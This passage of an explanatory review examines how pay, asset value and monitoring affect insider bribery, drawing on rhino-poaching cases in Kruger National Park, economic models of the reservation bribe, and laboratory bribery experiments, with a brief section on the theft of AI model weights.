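# Bribery and theft by insiders who guard valuable assets: the effects of pay, asset value and monitoring

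## Insiders, guards and what they can sell

Insider theft is the theft of a valuable asset by, or with the help of, the people who guard or handle it. In the last days of 2018, two field rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park, Lucky Mkanzi and Nzima Joel Sihlangu, killed two of the park's rhinos and sold the horns. A court sentenced each of them to 20 years in prison and later ordered them to pay 836,600 rand, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *Court Grants Confiscation Order against Convicted Former Field Rangers* (2025). Such work pays little compared with the value of what it protects. A June 2026 job advertisement, SANParks' *Biodiversity Social Project*, offered armed monitors at another national park 311 rand a day for duties that included anti-poaching patrols. The National Prosecuting Authority's *Six Accused Allegedly Involved in the Rhino Horn Trafficking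 Syndicate* (2025) valued 964 horns at 250 million rand, or about 830 days of that wage for each horn.

An asset needs guards because it is worth stealing, and that same value gives a thief money to bribe them. Customs officials, bank clerks, warehouse staff and system administrators are all in the ranger's position to some degree. Much of the research focuses on three quantities: what the asset is worth to a thief, what the guard earns, and how likely a corrupt guard is to get caught. The same problem now arises at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), where some staff can reach computer files that are very expensive to produce but easy to copy.

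An insider is anyone, honest or corrupt, whose job gives them legitimate access to an asset or knowledge of how its owner protects it. Some security writers use the term more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), for example, defines a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. That definition suits investigations of past incidents, but the broader one is better for studying pay, because pay may affect which people with access turn corrupt, and seeing that effect requires looking at the honest ones too. Collusion is when an insider helps an outside thief.

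### Four things to sell

The least an insider can sell is information, such as where the rhinos are, where tomorrow's patrols will go or which camera is broken. In *Landscape of fear*, a study of crime in and around Kruger, Rademeyer (2023) describes syndicates that recruit park staff for this purpose. He quotes the head ranger as saying that nobody can now get in to poach without an inside link or inside information. A tip may take a single phone call, and more than a decade ago the security chief of a Kenyan reserve said in a story carried by the American radio station WFDD that he had heard of people being paid about $3,500 for such a call.

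A guard can also sell inaction, by staying away from a waterhole for an hour or leaving an alarm unanswered. This is hard to investigate because bribery has to be distinguished from laziness or bad luck.

Selling access means opening a gate, lending a key or password, or bringing in something the thief needs. Rademeyer describes a laundry worker in Kruger who took thousands of rand to carry a rifle into the park and hide it in the linen.

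An insider can also take the asset and hand it over. This requires the most of the insider and usually leaves the most evidence, including physical traces that someone who only passed on the asset's location would not carry. Daily Maverick's *Bloodied boots and cartridge cases* (2026) recounts that when rangers stopped their senior colleague Rodney Landela near a freshly killed rhino in 2016, investigators found the animal's DNA on his boots and clothing.

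A single theft may require several of these services from different people. A park official told Rademeyer that a syndicate needs a corrupt guard at the gate, a field ranger who knows where the patrols and the rhinos are, and somebody who can drive around the park and look after a weapon. Each of them sees only part of the crime. The head ranger, Cathy Dreyer, said many staff think of poaching as pulling the trigger and cutting off the horn, and do not count passing on patrol positions. The laundry worker did not think she had poached anything. If that attitude is common, insiders may have the fewest qualms about selling the services that are hardest to trace.

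### Bribery and its neighbours

Bribery is offering or giving an insider a benefit in return for a breach of duty, as when a poacher pays a ranger for the patrol schedule. Three other things look like bribery to an outsider.

- Theft on the insider's own account involves no outsider who buys the deed. A cashier slips notes from the till into a pocket.
- Extortion works by threat. A gang member tells a ranger that he knows where the ranger's children go to school. (Writers on corruption also use the word for an official who demands money for something the payer is already owed, such as a customs officer who will not release legal goods without a payment.)
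- A planted accomplice is the thief's partner before becoming an employee. A syndicate sends one of its own people to apply for a job as a gate guard.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better salary gives a bribed insider more to lose, so it should raise the reservation bribe, the smallest bribe that insider would accept. It has much less effect on someone whose family is under threat, and may have none on a planted accomplice, who took the job to help with the theft. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders who did harm turned after joining, rather than infiltrating deliberately. Plants may be undercounted, though, because a competent one is presumably harder to find than an employee who went wrong.

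Actual cases often mix bribery with other kinds of pressure. Rademeyer describes an approach that combines extortion and bribery, in which the syndicate reminds a ranger that his wife is at home alone with the children. The ranger then starts to supply information and receives a first payment of R25,000. In another version, a stranger in a bar gives a ranger a set of tyres he cannot afford, and only months later explains what he wants in return. Debt can also put pressure on rangers. A mid-level Kruger manager told Ngwenya, in *Poachers' partners*, an investigation based on interviews with people who had worked in and around the park, that rangers hand over identity books and bank cards to loan sharks as security, and that some sell information to get them back. It would be hard to tell whether such a ranger acted out of greed or desperation, and a court that hears only about the payment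 will probably call it a bribe.

### Three meanings of "poorly paid"

People who explain insider crime by low pay can mean quite different things by it.

Pay can be low relative to the cost of living. The International Ranger Federation's *State of the Ranger* (2024) surveyed 1,286 rangers in 81 countries, with Latin America over-represented. About 86% said they earned at least their country's minimum wage, yet 37% said their wages did not cover their basic needs. If this kind of hardship drives corruption, a raise that lets staff meet their basic needs should reduce corruption, and further raises should help much less.

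An insider's pay can be low compared with other jobs or with what colleagues earn. The comparison with other jobs gives the job premium, which is how much more the insider's job pays than the best job they could get if dismissed. This premium can be high even when pay is low relative to the cost of living. Rademeyer puts unemployment in the area along Kruger's western boundary at 46.5% in late 2022, counting people who had given up looking for work. A ranger there who supports a large extended family may be unable to make ends meet but still have one of the better jobs available, and so have a lot to lose if dismissed.

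The comparison with colleagues is more about fairness. A former ranger told Ngwenya that white staff earned more than black staff for the same work, and gave this as the reason for leaving. Someone with that grievance might feel entitled to make up the difference, even if their wage covers the bills. This is one person's account. When Ngwenya asked more broadly about low pay and debt, a Kruger spokesperson called rangers' wages competitive.

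Pay can also be low relative to the value of the asset. Landela took home about R19,000 a month as a regional ranger, and the veterinary technician arrested with him earned about R9,000, according to Daily Maverick's *High-flying former Kruger Park ranger claims he was framed for rhino poaching*. By the prosecutors' 2025 valuation, one horn was worth nearly 14 months of Landela's take-home pay. In October 2026 a court sentenced both men to ten years for killing the rhino. SANParks, the state agency that runs Kruger, said that "greed rather than need" lay behind the offences, according to allAfrica's *Two Former Officials Sentenced for the Illegal Killing of a White Rhino*. An employer has reasons to prefer that explanation, but Landela earned twice what the technician did and held a post that many colleagues would have wanted, so hardship is not the obvious explanation in his case.

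Ordinary raises do little to change pay that is low relative to the asset's value. Doubling a wage of R311 a day would still leave a horn worth about 415 days' earnings, down from about 830. Low relative pay is also the only kind of low pay likely to apply to a senior engineer at an AI company, who may be rich and still earn a small fraction of what the company's main asset is worth. A finding that low pay goes with corruption therefore applies to such an engineer only if it concerns pay relative to the asset, and a study of hungry officials may have very little relevance.

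### Model weights

An AI system such as a chatbot is a very long calculation. It turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many successive layers, and turns the result back into words. The multipliers are, roughly, the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. To train a model, developers start with random weights and have computers adjust them slightly, over and over, so that the model gets better at predicting enormous quantities of text and, later, at the tasks people give it. For the most capable models, this occupies large numbers of specialised computers and costs a great deal of money. The finished product is a set of files full of numbers, plus a comparatively short program for applying them.

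An exact copy of those files gives the same calculation as the original. Whoever holds the copy, the program and enough suitable computers can run the model without having paid for the training, and can also train it further for purposes the developer forbids. The files are large but not unmanageable. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes for each, fills two terabytes, which is a conspicuous amount to send out over a company's network and fits on a drive the size of a wallet. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Theft is a concern only for those who keep them secret.)

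Employees could sell counterparts of all four services that rangers sell: they could tell an outsider which machines hold the files, ignore a security alert, lend out a password, or copy the weights themselves. Copying leaves the original in place for its owner to use, so the only signs of the theft may be in records of who read or moved the files, whereas a stolen horn leaves a carcass and a stolen banknote leaves the till short. A thief can sell a horn only once but could sell copied weights to several buyers and keep a set, although each extra copy in circulation probably lowers the price of the next. Police who seize a drive cannot be sure that it holds the only stolen copy, so the seizure may not take the weights off the market as seizing a horn would.

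Anyone can spend a banknote, but running a large AI model takes expensive hardware and skilled people, so the serious buyers of stolen model weights are likely to be few and well resourced. RAND, an American research institute, rates the protection of model weights on a scale from SL1, which is meant to stop amateur attackers, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

### The cases nobody counts

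Researchers study insider corruption through economic models, laboratory experiments, episodes in which a government changed its officials' pay, surveys and interviews, court records, and trials of audits and surveillance. For digital assets, they have mostly reports of individual cases. Data from real workplaces either omit undetected collusion or rely on guesses about it. Experimenters can record bribes in the laboratory, but the sums are small and participants don't risk prison. Models need a detection probability, the chance that a corrupt insider is caught and punished, which is usually unknown outside the laboratory.

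The Kruger prosecutions suggest that catching insiders depends partly on luck. In April 2026 a court convicted two gate guards and a mechanic over a rhino killed in 2021. Daily Maverick's *Kruger insiders convicted of rhino poaching in landmark Skukuza case* (2026) reports that investigators traced the three through a phone left beside the carcass and never identified the shooters. Two other rangers, who killed a rhino while on patrol in 2018, were suspected because tourists heard gunfire, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *Two Former Field Rangers Sentenced for Rhino Poaching-Related Offences* (2025). Landela had seen the patrol roster for the day of his arrest, but a corporal added the area to the patrols after the roster had gone out. Prosecutors also cited about R1 million in unexplained payments to Landela between 2013 and 2016 as possible proceeds of crime. He denied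 any part in a syndicate. If the prosecutors were right, he had been profiting from crime for years before the added patrol led to his arrest.

Estimates of how many staff are involved therefore vary widely. Rademeyer reports fears that as many as 40% of Kruger's law-enforcement staff help poachers or are corrupt in some other way, and some of the people he cites put staff involvement at 70%. At the time of his study, auditors and police had found evidence of syndicate payments to at least 50 people, equivalent to 2% of the park's workforce of about 2,500. These figures cover different groups, so they do not strictly conflict, but the range is too wide to be used to judge whether a new policy has worked.

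Arrest counts can mislead about how common collusion is. Suppose that insiders collude in 100 thefts a year and investigators uncover 10% of them, which makes 10 recorded cases. Better monitoring then halves the thefts to 50 and raises the share uncovered to 30%. Recorded cases rise to 15, so collusion appears to have grown by 50% even though it halved. Arrest counts can also distort comparisons between groups. If senior, well-paid insiders are better at hiding their involvement, badly paid insiders will look more corrupt by comparison than they are.

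Court records probably also over-represent insiders who took the asset themselves, because they leave blood, cartridge cases and vehicle tracks. Interviews with poachers provide one check on this. For *Illegal Hunting and Bushmeat Trade around Save Valley Conservancy*, Zisadza, Mrewa and colleagues (2025) interviewed 133 illegal hunters in Zimbabwe, who mostly killed antelope and other game for meat. When describing how rangers co-operated, the hunters mentioned information on where to hunt (29%) more often than sharing in the hunt and the sale (13%) or letting hunters in for a bribe (11%). Bushmeat is worth far less than rhino horn, so the proportions may differ for rhino poaching. The researchers also warn that respondents may have withheld information.

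Another check is to look for bribes in insiders' bank accounts. The Egmont Group's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026), a notice to the national agencies that track suspicious payments, lists unusual deposits into rangers' accounts among its warning signs. This only catches insiders who deposit the money. The bribes that a former ranger described to Ngwenya came in small notes, and some of the money was spent on rounds of drinks.

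There is at least a count of poached rhinos, even where nobody knows which losses involved an insider. The Egmont Group reports 352 rhinos poached in South Africa in 2025, 175 of them in Kruger. There may be no such count for stolen model weights, because someone can copy them without the developer ever finding out.

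## Economic models of when a guard accepts a bribe

Economists usually describe bribery as a problem among an owner, the owner's guard, and an outsider who gains if the guard breaks the rules. The field's early models share this set-up, according to *The microeconomics of corruption. A review of thirty years of research* (Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo, 2016). The owner cannot watch the guard all the time, so the owner has to make honesty worth more to the guard than the bribe.

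Many of these models build on *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which discusses police officers and others who enforce rules. Among other things, it proposes monitoring enforcers and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that those who lost their jobs for corruption would also lose the extra pay. The extra pay deters bribery only with monitoring, because a guard who runs no risk of detection can keep both the salary and the bribe, however high the salary is. In *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, Wadho (2012) shows formally that without audits, no finite wage deters tax inspectors from taking bribes.

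### The reservation bribe

Suppose a thief offers a guard a bribe of B dollars for one act of collusion, which is detected with probability p. If detected, the guard loses L, which is the job premium over the guard's remaining years in the job plus the penalty (fines, prison and anything else the guard would pay to avoid).

Some guards can keep the bribe even if investigators catch them, perhaps because the money has already gone to a relative or a creditor. A guard who accepts then gains B for certain and loses L with probability p, so the average loss is pL. A guard who cares only about the average result accepts if B is more than pL, the reservation bribe, and refuses if it is less.

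If the authorities confiscate the bribe when they detect it, the guard keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Accepting is then worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive only if B is more than pL/(1 − p). This threshold is always higher than pL, the threshold without confiscation, but the difference is small when detection is unlikely.

Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an MIT course, presents the version of Becker and Stigler's model with confiscation. The guard earns w and could earn v elsewhere. After taking a bribe b, the guard ends up with v if detected, which happens with probability p, and with w + b if not. The wage that just deters the bribe satisfies w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b), or w − v = b(1 − p)/p. This is the confiscation formula solved for the premium, with no penalty apart from losing the job.

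In this illustrative example, a guard's job pays $2,400 a year more than the next-best job, and the guard expects to keep it for 10 years. Without discounting, the premium is worth $24,000. The penalty for being caught adds $20,000, so the guard's total loss if caught, L, is $44,000. If the detection probability is 0.1 and the guard keeps the bribe even when caught, the reservation bribe is $4,400. The table shows how the reservation bribe changes when these assumptions change.

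| Case | L | p | Reservation bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $44,000 | 0.1 | $4,400 |
| Authorities confiscate the bribe | $44,000 | 0.1 | $4,889 |
| Only one year left in the job | $22,400 | 0.1 | $2,240 |
| Twice the premium | $68,000 | 0.1 | $6,800 |
| Twice the detection probability | $44,000 | 0.2 | $8,800 |
| Premium of $18,000 a year | $200,000 | 0.1 | $20,000 |
| Much better detection | $44,000 | about 0.45 | $20,000 |

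To deter an offer of $20,000, the owner would have to raise the premium from $2,400 to $18,000 a year or raise the detection probability from 0.1 to about 0.45. Raising pay has little effect here because a guard who takes the bribe has only a one-in-ten chance of losing the premium, so each extra dollar of premium, totaled over the guard's career, adds 10 cents to the reservation bribe. Better detection has a larger effect because it makes both dismissal and the penalty more likely.

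In theory, it would be cheaper to leave pay and monitoring unchanged and raise the penalty to $176,000. The simplest theories of crime predict that firms will monitor very little and punish very heavily. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) investigated why firms nonetheless spend so much on catching dishonest staff. They found it most plausible that the law restricts penalty clauses in employment contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. Both would also give firms a reason to pay premium wages.

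The formula treats a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today, but most people value the later dollar less. If the guard discounts future income at 10% a year, the premium is worth about $14,700 and the reservation bribe falls to about $3,500. A ranger who needs money this week to get a bank card back from a lender may discount far more steeply, and then a good long-term salary would deter very little. On the other hand, risk-averse people are easier to deter from corruption than the risk-neutral people in most models, as Polinsky and Shavell (2001) point out in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*.

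People also refuse bribes because they think it wrong to take them. Let M be the smallest payment that would compensate a guard for doing something they think is wrong. The guard needs this compensation whether or not anyone finds out, so the reservation bribe becomes pL + M if a guard who is caught can keep the bribe, and (pL + M)/(1 − p) if not. In Wadho's model, people are either corruptible, with M equal to zero, or honest, in which case they refuse any sum. Most real guards are presumably somewhere in between.

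Moral cost (M) and the probability of detection (p) both depend on what the thief wants to buy. Many Kruger staff did not count passing on patrol positions as poaching, so M may be close to zero for such a tip. Tips are also hard to trace. If p is 0.02 for a tip, the guard in the example would give one for any bribe over $880, but would still want $4,400 to open a gate.

Monitoring can also affect M. Schulze and Frank, in *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation*, found in a laboratory experiment that monitoring deterred some corruption but also destroyed participants' own motivation to be honest. If M is $3,000, the reservation bribe is $7,400. If closer monitoring raised p from 0.1 to 0.15 but reduced M to zero, the reservation bribe would fall to $6,600, and the owner would have paid for monitoring that made the guard easier to bribe.

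L includes any bribes the guard expects to collect later, since dismissal ends those too. Olken cites a study by Niehaus and Sukhtankar of an Indian employment programme in which officials stole by putting fake workers on the rolls. When theft from daily-wage projects became more valuable, theft from piece-rate projects declined, apparently because the officials had more to lose and took fewer risks. A guard may therefore turn down a large bribe to protect a steady income from small ones.

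### What the thief can pay

The asset's value does not affect the reservation bribe, but it does affect the maximum offer, which is the most a thief can pay insiders and still expect to break even. The maximum offer is roughly the sale price times the chance that the theft succeeds, minus the other costs of the theft and the thief's own expected punishment. If the asset sells for $50,000 and the theft has a 70% chance of success, the expected revenue is $35,000. If shooters, vehicles and middlemen cost $10,000 and the thief counts the risk of prison as a $5,000 cost, the maximum offer is $20,000.

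Collusion is possible whenever the thief's maximum offer exceeds the guard's reservation bribe, which is p times L plus any moral cost. In the example, the maximum offer of $20,000 is well above the ranger's reservation bribe of $4,400. Comparing the asset's value with the wage alone can give the wrong answer. A customs officer who earns $60,000 and could earn the same elsewhere has no job premium to lose. With the same $20,000 penalty and detection probability, this officer's reservation bribe is $2,000, less than half the ranger's, even if the ranger earns a tenth as much.

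A rise in the asset's price can raise the maximum bribe more than proportionately. If the price doubles to $100,000 and the other costs stay the same, the maximum offer goes from $20,000 to $55,000. That is more than the $44,000 the guard could lose, so a guard who can keep the bribe would accept it even if detection were certain. If the authorities can confiscate the bribe, however, a detection probability of about 0.56 is enough to deter the guard. Confiscation makes little difference when bribes are small, but it may be essential when they are large compared with what the guard could lose.

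*Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares two theories of how civil servants' pay might affect corruption. In the first, officials weigh the bribe against the risk of losing their job. Pay is then of secondary importance because potential bribes dwarf it, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary pay rises do much to protect very valuable assets. In the second, officials take bribes because they feel underpaid, so pay matters much more. Corruption was lower in developing countries with better-paid civil servants, but the paper's tests could not establish which theory was right.

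An owner can also try to reduce the maximum offer directly, as reserves do when they cut off their rhinos' horns before poachers can.

When a deal is possible, the size of the bribe depends on bargaining. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the corrupt official gets a fixed share of the joint gain. The guard in the example would receive $15,320 with a 70% share and $9,080 with a 30% share. Reported bribes are therefore poor evidence of the least someone would accept. A Kenyan security chief had heard of people receiving $3,500 for a phone call. That amount would be an upper limit on their reservation bribes, and some of them might have made the call for much less.

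A guard and a thief may fail to make a deal even when both would profit. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons, although they leave them out of their main model. The thief may underestimate what the guard would want, or the guard may hold out for more than the thief has. After the payment, the guard can also threaten to report the crime unless he gets more, and the thief can threaten to expose the guard unless he gets the money back. People who foresee these threats may not make a deal at all. A syndicate that wants to keep bribing rangers has some reason to protect its reputation, so these obstacles probably deter beginners more than professionals.

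### Recovering the cost of high pay

The employer pays the premium of $18,000 a year to every guard, including those no thief would have approached. Becker and Stigler suggested that employers could recoup the cost by charging an entrance fee. In the example, a recruit would pay $180,000 on joining and get it back through ten years of premiums. The job would pay no more over the ten years than the next-best one, but a guard dismissed halfway through would lose $90,000.

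Taken literally, the scheme makes monitoring almost unnecessary. Audits use up real resources, whereas a fee only moves money from one party to another, so the owner could keep cutting audits and raising both the premium and the fee. Under Olken's formula, deterring a $20,000 bribe with no penalty apart from dismissal requires a premium worth $180,000 in total if p is 0.1 and $1.98 million if p is 0.01. Few recruits could pay a fee of either size, and rangers who already borrow from loan sharks certainly could not. Olken also objects that high fees would encourage the employer to dismiss honest workers without cause in order to sell their jobs again.

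With a forfeitable pension, the employer collects the money gradually instead. Suppose an employer pays $2,000 a year less than the going rate for ten years, then gives $20,000 to anyone who leaves with a clean record. The total cost is the same as paying the going rate throughout. After five years, a guard who keeps the job gives up another $10,000 in pay and receives $20,000, so dismissal would cost the guard $10,000. At the start of the last year, it would cost $18,000. This helps with guards close to retirement, who have little of an ordinary pay premium left to lose.

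Low starting pay followed by a pension does not deter new recruits, because on the first day the two cancel out and the guard has nothing to lose. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, use the term "trust fund" for what a worker would lose on dismissal. They show that pay which rises over a career is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted by the worker at the start. In several of the cases they examine, an employer who cannot charge an entrance fee does best by paying more than the market rate overall. A pension also deters only if the employer can withhold it. Under older English law, according to FindLaw, an official convicted of corruption had to repay the bribe but risked losing pension rights only on a second offence.

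### One insider or several

Most valuable assets have more than one guard. A thief who needs only one of them will look for the guard who will accept the smallest bribe. If 5% of staff would accept the thief's offer, the chance that a team includes at least one of them is 23% for a team of five, 64% for a team of 20 and 92% for a team of 50. A high average reservation bribe may therefore make little difference. A general pay rise protects the asset only if it is enough to deter the guard with the lowest reservation bribe, who may have a gambling debt or be about to retire. Reducing the number of people with access may protect the asset more.

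The thief still has to find the right person, and people who refuse may report the approach. Suppose that the thief approaches staff at random, that 5% accept, and that 20% of those who refuse report it, so that 19% of approaches are reported. If the thief keeps trying until someone accepts or makes a report, and the staff is large enough, the thief finds an accomplice about 21% of the time. This rises to about 83% if the thief can pick out people with an even chance of accepting. Information about who is in trouble is therefore very valuable to a thief, and the loan sharks who hold rangers' bank cards presumably have it.

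A thief who needs the help of three insiders is more likely to be reported than a thief who needs only one. If each insider independently has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 49%. This is one argument for multi-party authorisation, a rule that a sensitive action needs the approval of two or more people.

Having to bribe several guards also raises the total cost of the bribes. Three guards at $4,400 each would cost $13,200, which a thief with $20,000 can still afford. But if each guard has a separate 10% chance of giving the scheme away, and anyone caught exposes the rest, each guard's chance of being detected rises to about 27%. The reservation bribe is then about $11,900 each, or $35,800 for all three, so the owner has made the theft unprofitable without raising anyone's salary.

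These calculations assume that the insiders act independently, which is often untrue. Three friends on the same shift are much less likely to report each other than three strangers, and a corrupt supervisor may be able to choose the other two. The thief may also be able to choose whom to bribe in each role. The Kruger syndicates that need a gate guard, a field ranger and a driver can look for the person in each group who will take the smallest bribe.

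Corrupt colleagues can also make detection less likely. In one of Olken's examples, the detection probability is 1 − c, where c is the share of staff who are corrupt. With L at $44,000 and confiscation of the bribe, a guard would want at least $176,000 if 20% of colleagues are corrupt, but only $11,000 if 80% are. If thieves offer $20,000, every guard does better to accept once the corrupt share passes a tipping point of about 69%, and to refuse below it. The exact percentages mean little because real detection rates do not follow so neat a rule. However, a workplace can settle into being either honest or corrupt and stay that way, so a temporary crackdown or pay rise can have permanent effects if it gets the workforce past the tipping point.

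### Rewards instead of salaries

Some economists would rather pay guards for catching thieves than raise their salaries. *Corruption in the Ivory Trade*, an undergraduate course paper by Dunkelberger, applies this idea to elephant poaching. A ranger who has caught a poacher can report the full offence and collect a share of the fine, or take a bribe and report a smaller one. The two settle on a bribe by Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal, with an equal split. In the resulting formula, each extra dollar of salary lowers the bribe by 50 cents, while a higher reward rate raises it. Dunkelberger concludes that higher salaries encourage poaching by making it cheaper, and that governments should raise rewards instead.

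Dunkelberger's conclusion about salaries depends on the questionable step of equalising the two parties' total payoffs, including the ranger's salary, so that a better-paid ranger gets a smaller bribe. Nash bargaining would normally divide only what the parties gain compared with making no deal. Because nobody in the model dismisses a corrupt ranger, the ranger receives the salary with or without the bribe, and it would drop out of the calculation. If dismissal is possible, a higher salary raises the smallest bribe a ranger will accept, as in Becker and Stigler's model.

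There is a better argument for rewards. A guard who accepts a bribe loses the job premium only with probability p but gives up the reward for certain. A reward of R dollars therefore adds the full R to the reservation bribe, making it pL + R when the guard can keep the bribe. In the earlier example, a reward of $15,600 for turning in the thief would deter the $20,000 offer. The salary rise that does the same is also $15,600, but the owner must pay it to every guard every year. (The two figures match only because 10 years at a detection probability of 0.1 happens to multiply to one.)

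Rewards don't solve the problem of asset value. Burlando and Motta (2007), in *Self Reporting Reduces Corruption in Law Enforcement*, note that the government has to offer a bonus larger than any bribe the offender is willing to pay. They suggest letting offenders confess and pay a reduced fine directly to the state, so the officer collects neither a bribe nor a bonus. This could work for a factory that breaks pollution rules, but few rhino poachers seem likely to confess.

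The main objection to rewarding officers for each offender they report is that it gives them a reason to invent offenders. Polinsky and Shavell model officers who can frame innocent people, or extort money from them by threatening to. In their numerical example, the fine for an offence is $10,000. It would take a reward of $8,000 to stop officers from taking bribes, but any reward above $638 makes it worthwhile to frame people. The best policy is to pay $638 and put up with bribes of about $7,500. If officers have fewer opportunities to frame people and less bargaining power over bribes, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but officers extort $9,386 from each innocent person they could frame.

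Dunkelberger assumes this problem doesn't arise, reasoning that a ranger must produce either illegal ivory or an arrested poacher. That requirement makes fraud harder but doesn't rule it out, since a ranger with access to seized tusks could plant one in somebody's house. How far an owner can rely on rewards probably depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. A reward for reporting bribe offers looks especially easy to abuse if the only evidence is one person's word against another's.

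Rewards also affect how guards spend their time. Polinsky and Shavell expect officers to neglect work that helps the whole organisation but earns them no personal credit. A ranger, for example, might not pass a lead to another team or patrol an area regularly enough to keep poachers away. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* similarly argues that enforcers paid for each detection may monitor less intensively than the public would like, because strong deterrence reduces their income.

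Penalties for corruption can affect effort too. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied an inspector who checks a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. This could happen, for example, if the inspector had been searching for violations to collect bribes and now stops looking. They still conclude that society should wipe out bribery, because it is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

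A mixture of salary and rewards may be the sensible compromise. *Tax Evasion, Corruption, and the Remuneration of Heterogeneous Inspectors* finds that paying tax inspectors purely by commission is best only if all of them are corruptible. If some are honest, the best scheme combines commission with a wage.

### When deterring bribes costs too much

Even the best scheme for deterring bribes may cost more than it saves. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) compare three levels of pay for tax inspectors, some of whom are dishonest. The government could match what the inspectors would earn elsewhere, or pay an "efficiency wage" high enough to deter bribes. It could also pay a "capitulation wage", which is lower than other employers pay, knowing that only dishonest people would take the job and that they would live partly on bribes. Besley and McLaren set out the conditions under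 which each wage leaves the government with the most tax revenue after paying the inspectors.

The earlier example shows that capitulation can be the cheapest choice. An owner with 100 guards would have to spend an extra $1.56 million a year to deter bribes of $20,000 through pay alone. If each stolen asset is worth $50,000, the extra pay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 31 thefts a year. An owner who loses ten assets a year would save money by accepting the losses or finding another way to prevent them.

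Besley and McLaren treat the detection probability as fixed. Wadho lets the government choose how much to audit, which gives it another way to deter bribes without raising pay, so capitulation makes sense mainly where auditing is expensive. In very dishonest societies, efficiency wages raise the most revenue in Besley and McLaren's model, but in Wadho's the wage needed to deter bribes becomes prohibitive. This is because a bribe in Wadho's model requires a dishonest taxpayer as well as a dishonest inspector, so an inspector can expect more bribes in a more dishonest society. Wadho quotes a cross-country estimate by Van Rijckeghem and Weder that nearly eliminating corruption through pay alone would take civil-service wages of two to eight times the manufacturing wage. Even the low end of that range would be a large expense for a poor country.

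In the extreme case, bribes are so lucrative that people will pay to become inspectors. Wadho compares this to ancient Rome, where tax farmers paid in advance for the right to collect taxes in an area. Becker and Stigler's recruits also pay an entrance fee, but they get it back only by staying honest, whereas a tax farmer paid for the chance to collect more than he had spent.

Capitulation is easier to defend for taxes than for most guarded assets. Unpaid tax is money, so a government can weigh it directly against the cost of wages and audits. A park that tolerates corrupt rangers may lose its last rhinos, and the price of their horns is a poor measure of that loss. The policy may also be hard to reverse. Low pay fills the workforce with people who came for the bribes, and if Olken's tipping point exists, their presence lowers the risk of detection for everyone else. An owner who later decides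 to deter bribes would then need a larger pay rise or a harsher crackdown than at the start.

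## Laboratory experiments on pay and bribe-taking

Experimenters study bribery by paying volunteers to play a game in which one of them may sell a favour at someone else's expense. They can vary pay while keeping the risk of detection the same, or vary the risk while keeping pay the same. This helps to show whether higher pay discourages bribe-taking because people fear losing it or because they feel fairly treated, which could matter even with no chance of detection.

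### How a bribery game works

Several experiments use a game that Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner designed, in which one participant plays a briber and another an official. In each round, the briber can offer the official money. The official accepts or refuses it, then chooses between an honest action and a corrupt one that benefits the briber and harms a third party. If the official takes the money, there is a small chance that the computer disqualifies both players and wipes out their earnings from the game.

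*The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility* (van Veldhuizen, 2012) uses a version in which the third party is a charity. Each session at the University of Amsterdam began with a fund of €50 for a charity that a participant had picked, such as the Red Cross. Every corrupt action by an official took 30 points, or 30 cents, out of the fund. The table shows the payoffs, in points per round, when the official earns the low wage.

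| | Honest action | Corrupt action |
|---|---|---|
| Briber | 36 | 56 |
| Official | 36 | 30 |
| Charity | 0 | −30 |

Bribers made at least one offer in 34 of the 38 pairs, although a briber who expected the official to care only about money would have offered nothing. Such an official would accept the bribe and then act honestly, since the honest action pays 6 points more. The same two people played together for 25 rounds, and many returned favours, although nothing forced the official to keep to the deal. A poaching syndicate likewise cannot sue a ranger who takes its money and does nothing in return.

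### Higher pay and accepted bribes

Van Veldhuizen's main experiment had 76 participants, mostly students. Low-wage officials earned the same as a briber who received no help, and high-wage officials earned more. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk of disqualification. Over the whole game, low-wage officials made an average of 943 points and high-wage officials made 1,420.

Low-wage officials accepted 80% of the bribes they were offered, and high-wage officials accepted 44%. The gap widened as players gained experience, and from round 11 onwards the rates were 91% and 38%. These later figures come from only 12 low-wage and 15 high-wage officials, because some bribers had stopped making offers or had never made any. Even so, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

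Pay had less effect on whether officials acted corruptly than on whether they accepted bribes. In the later rounds, the share of offers that led to the corrupt action was 27 percentage points lower among high-wage officials. This is about half the gap in acceptance rates, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The gap is smaller partly because officials kept around three in ten accepted bribes without taking the corrupt action. An asset's owner cares mainly about the corrupt act, so the acceptance rates probably overstate how much protection the higher wage gave.

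A similar gap between taking a bribe and doing the favour it was meant to buy appeared in an experiment whose participants thought they were doing an ordinary job. For *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, Armantier and Boly (2008) hired 166 people in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, to mark 20 dictation papers. The 11th paper had a banknote taped inside it, with a message asking the marker to find few mistakes. That paper contained 20 mistakes, and the pass mark was 15. The markers worked alone behind closed doors and learned that the job was an experiment only at a later meeting. Another 125 people marked the same papers in a Montreal laboratory, and they knew from the start that they were in an experiment.

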